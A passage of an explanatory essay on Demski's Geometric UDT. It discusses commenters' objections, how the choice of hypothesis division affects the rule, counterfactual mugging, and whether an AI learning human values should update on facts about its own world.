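The formula needs a condition that Demski's post leaves out. A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. If rainbows and puppies matter only in the machine's own world, making what people don't value is worth nothing on either hypothesis. The losses are then 100 and 90, and their product, 9,000, is higher than for any other policy. Taken literally, the formula would rank the worst policy first in Demski's easiest example. Excluding any policy that is worse than the fallback on at least one hypothesis fixes this, and the commenter agreed that the problem is easy to assume away.

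Demski himself raises a harder problem. Suppose that staples are good according to one hypothesis and equally bad according to another. Any gain for one hypothesis is then a loss for the other, so the best the agent can do is give both a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero even if the swap would greatly benefit both rainbow lovers and puppy lovers, so Geometric UDT is indifferent between making the swap and keeping to the fallback. When a commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair makes the whole approach fail, Demski agreed.

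Leaving the pair out of the product when neither of its members can gain would not help if the swap also changed the number of staples even slightly. The swap would then be a loss on one of the two hypotheses, and the condition against losses would rule it out. In the extreme case, every hypothesis has an exact opposite, so no policy can improve on any other for all of them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning techniques, which produce very broad sets of hypotheses. He suggests that the policy might only have to be good for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which designers would choose so that it very probably includes human values. To choose it, they would need to know a good deal about human values before the machine starts to learn them.

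### What counts as a separate hypothesis?

The result also depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. If two hypotheses share a fixed gain, the product of their gains is largest when each gets half. If we split one of them into two identical hypotheses with half the probability each, its gain enters the product twice, and its share rises to two thirds. Demski offers a second version of the rule that reduces this effect by raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability. In this example the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the hypothesis that was split and the other one each get half again.

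In this version, changing the units of a gain multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the policies stay in the same order. A commenter worried that the version would give more weight to improbable hypotheses when gains are below 1, since raising such a number to a smaller power makes it larger, but this seems mistaken because the order doesn't depend on the units.

In both versions, the designer must still make a more important choice, which is whether to put two possibilities in the same hypothesis. In a counterfactual mugging, an agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses refuses to pay Omega after tails, because paying is then a loss. An agent with one hypothesis covering both results pays, because paying gains $4,950 on average. Similarly, when a digit of pi replaces the coin, only an agent with "even" and "odd" in one hypothesis will pay after proving that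 the digit is even, as Slepnev wanted.

In February 2026, Demski suggested that the division into hypotheses should express what the agent is morally uncertain about. With a single hypothesis that covers every world, Geometric UDT becomes ordinary UDT, and the rainbow machine goes back to ignoring the evidence. If every fact might bear on what the agent should care about, the agent behaves updatefully. It may then reasonably refuse Omega because it wants to do well in the real world, whichever that is, and how the coin landed is part of what makes a world the real one. Demski said he had not fully worked this out. For a logical prior, it would mean asking which mathematical statements bear on the agent's values instead of what odds to put on each statement.

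A possibility treated as a separate hypothesis can also rule out a policy by itself. Suppose the two hypotheses are Earth, which includes both results of the coin, and Lizard World. The updateful fallback refuses to pay Omega, which earns the lizards' reward. Paying would gain $4,950 on Earth but lose that reward, so the condition against losses rules it out, even if the reward is only a dollar and Lizard World has a prior probability of one in a billion. Ordinary UDT would pay in that case. The same condition ensures that no strange world can make the agent do worse on Earth than an updateful agent would.

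### Is it a mistake to make only rainbows?

One commenter doubted that the nosy example reveals any problem. If rainbows or puppies matter equally in every world, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The commenter thought the machine seems wrong to us because people want to follow a good process for working out what they value, rather than holding even odds on some ideal list of values, and that a well-built AI would follow that process.

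Demski answered that even odds can mean two things. If a half-and-half mixture of rainbows and puppies best describes what people want, he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. But the odds may express uncertainty about whether people truly value only rainbows or only puppies. If they value puppies, making only rainbows is a catastrophe the builders could have avoided.

The commenter replied that both hypotheses are still nosy under this second reading, so the expected value of making rainbows is still higher. Demski said the crux was whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility, or should sometimes prefer an action that it knows is better by its true values, even though it doesn't know what those values are. He compared the second approach to statistical methods whose guarantees hold whatever the true value of an unknown quantity is.

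Geometric UDT offers such a guarantee relative to an updateful machine, but not relative to ordinary UDT. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Geometric UDT's policy is worth 100. If they value puppies, the figures are 0 and 90. Geometric UDT is therefore a form of insurance. Its average value is 5 lower by the honest prior, but someone who judges policies by their worst case would choose it. Demski mentions a similar justification, in which uncertainty about values doesn't come with definite probabilities, but says it isn't the argument he was making.

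The insurance also weakens the original case for updateless choice. An agent that still judges the two policies by its honest prior would want to replace Geometric UDT with ordinary UDT. Only an agent that accepts the fair prior as the right standard has no such reason to switch.

### Learning values without bargaining

Another commenter proposed a simpler solution, arguing that the builders should have told the machine to make its own actions match the values it observes around it, rather than to maximise whatever pattern it finds in people's values everywhere. Under every hypothesis, only the machine's own world would then count, so making what people value would be worth 95 and no other policy would be worth more than 50.

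If people's values are nosy, however, a machine that follows this instruction disregards part of what they want. It would also turn down the swap worth 300 and 270. That swap surrounds people who love rainbows with puppies for the sake of rainbows in a world that may not exist. Whether refusing it is a fault depends on whether one finds that trade acceptable.

A more selective approach would let an agent update on facts that determine what its values refer to and remain updateless about everything else. Suppose an AI is instructed to help the creatures of the world it comes from, and its prior assigns a million times more probability to an alien planet than to Earth. An updateless AI on Earth might adopt a policy that helps the aliens slightly and ruins the Earth. If it updated on where it comes from, it would help people.

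But facts about what an agent should value are hard to separate from other facts. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and $10 in an opaque one if it expects the AI to take only the transparent box, and otherwise leaves both empty. The AI sees the $1,000 and reasons that the world it comes from is one where both boxes are full. If it cares only about that world, it takes both boxes. The predictor expects this from an AI that reasons this way, so it leaves both boxes empty. To avoid this, the AI has to update on which planet it comes from but not on what it sees in the box, although both facts help to identify its world.
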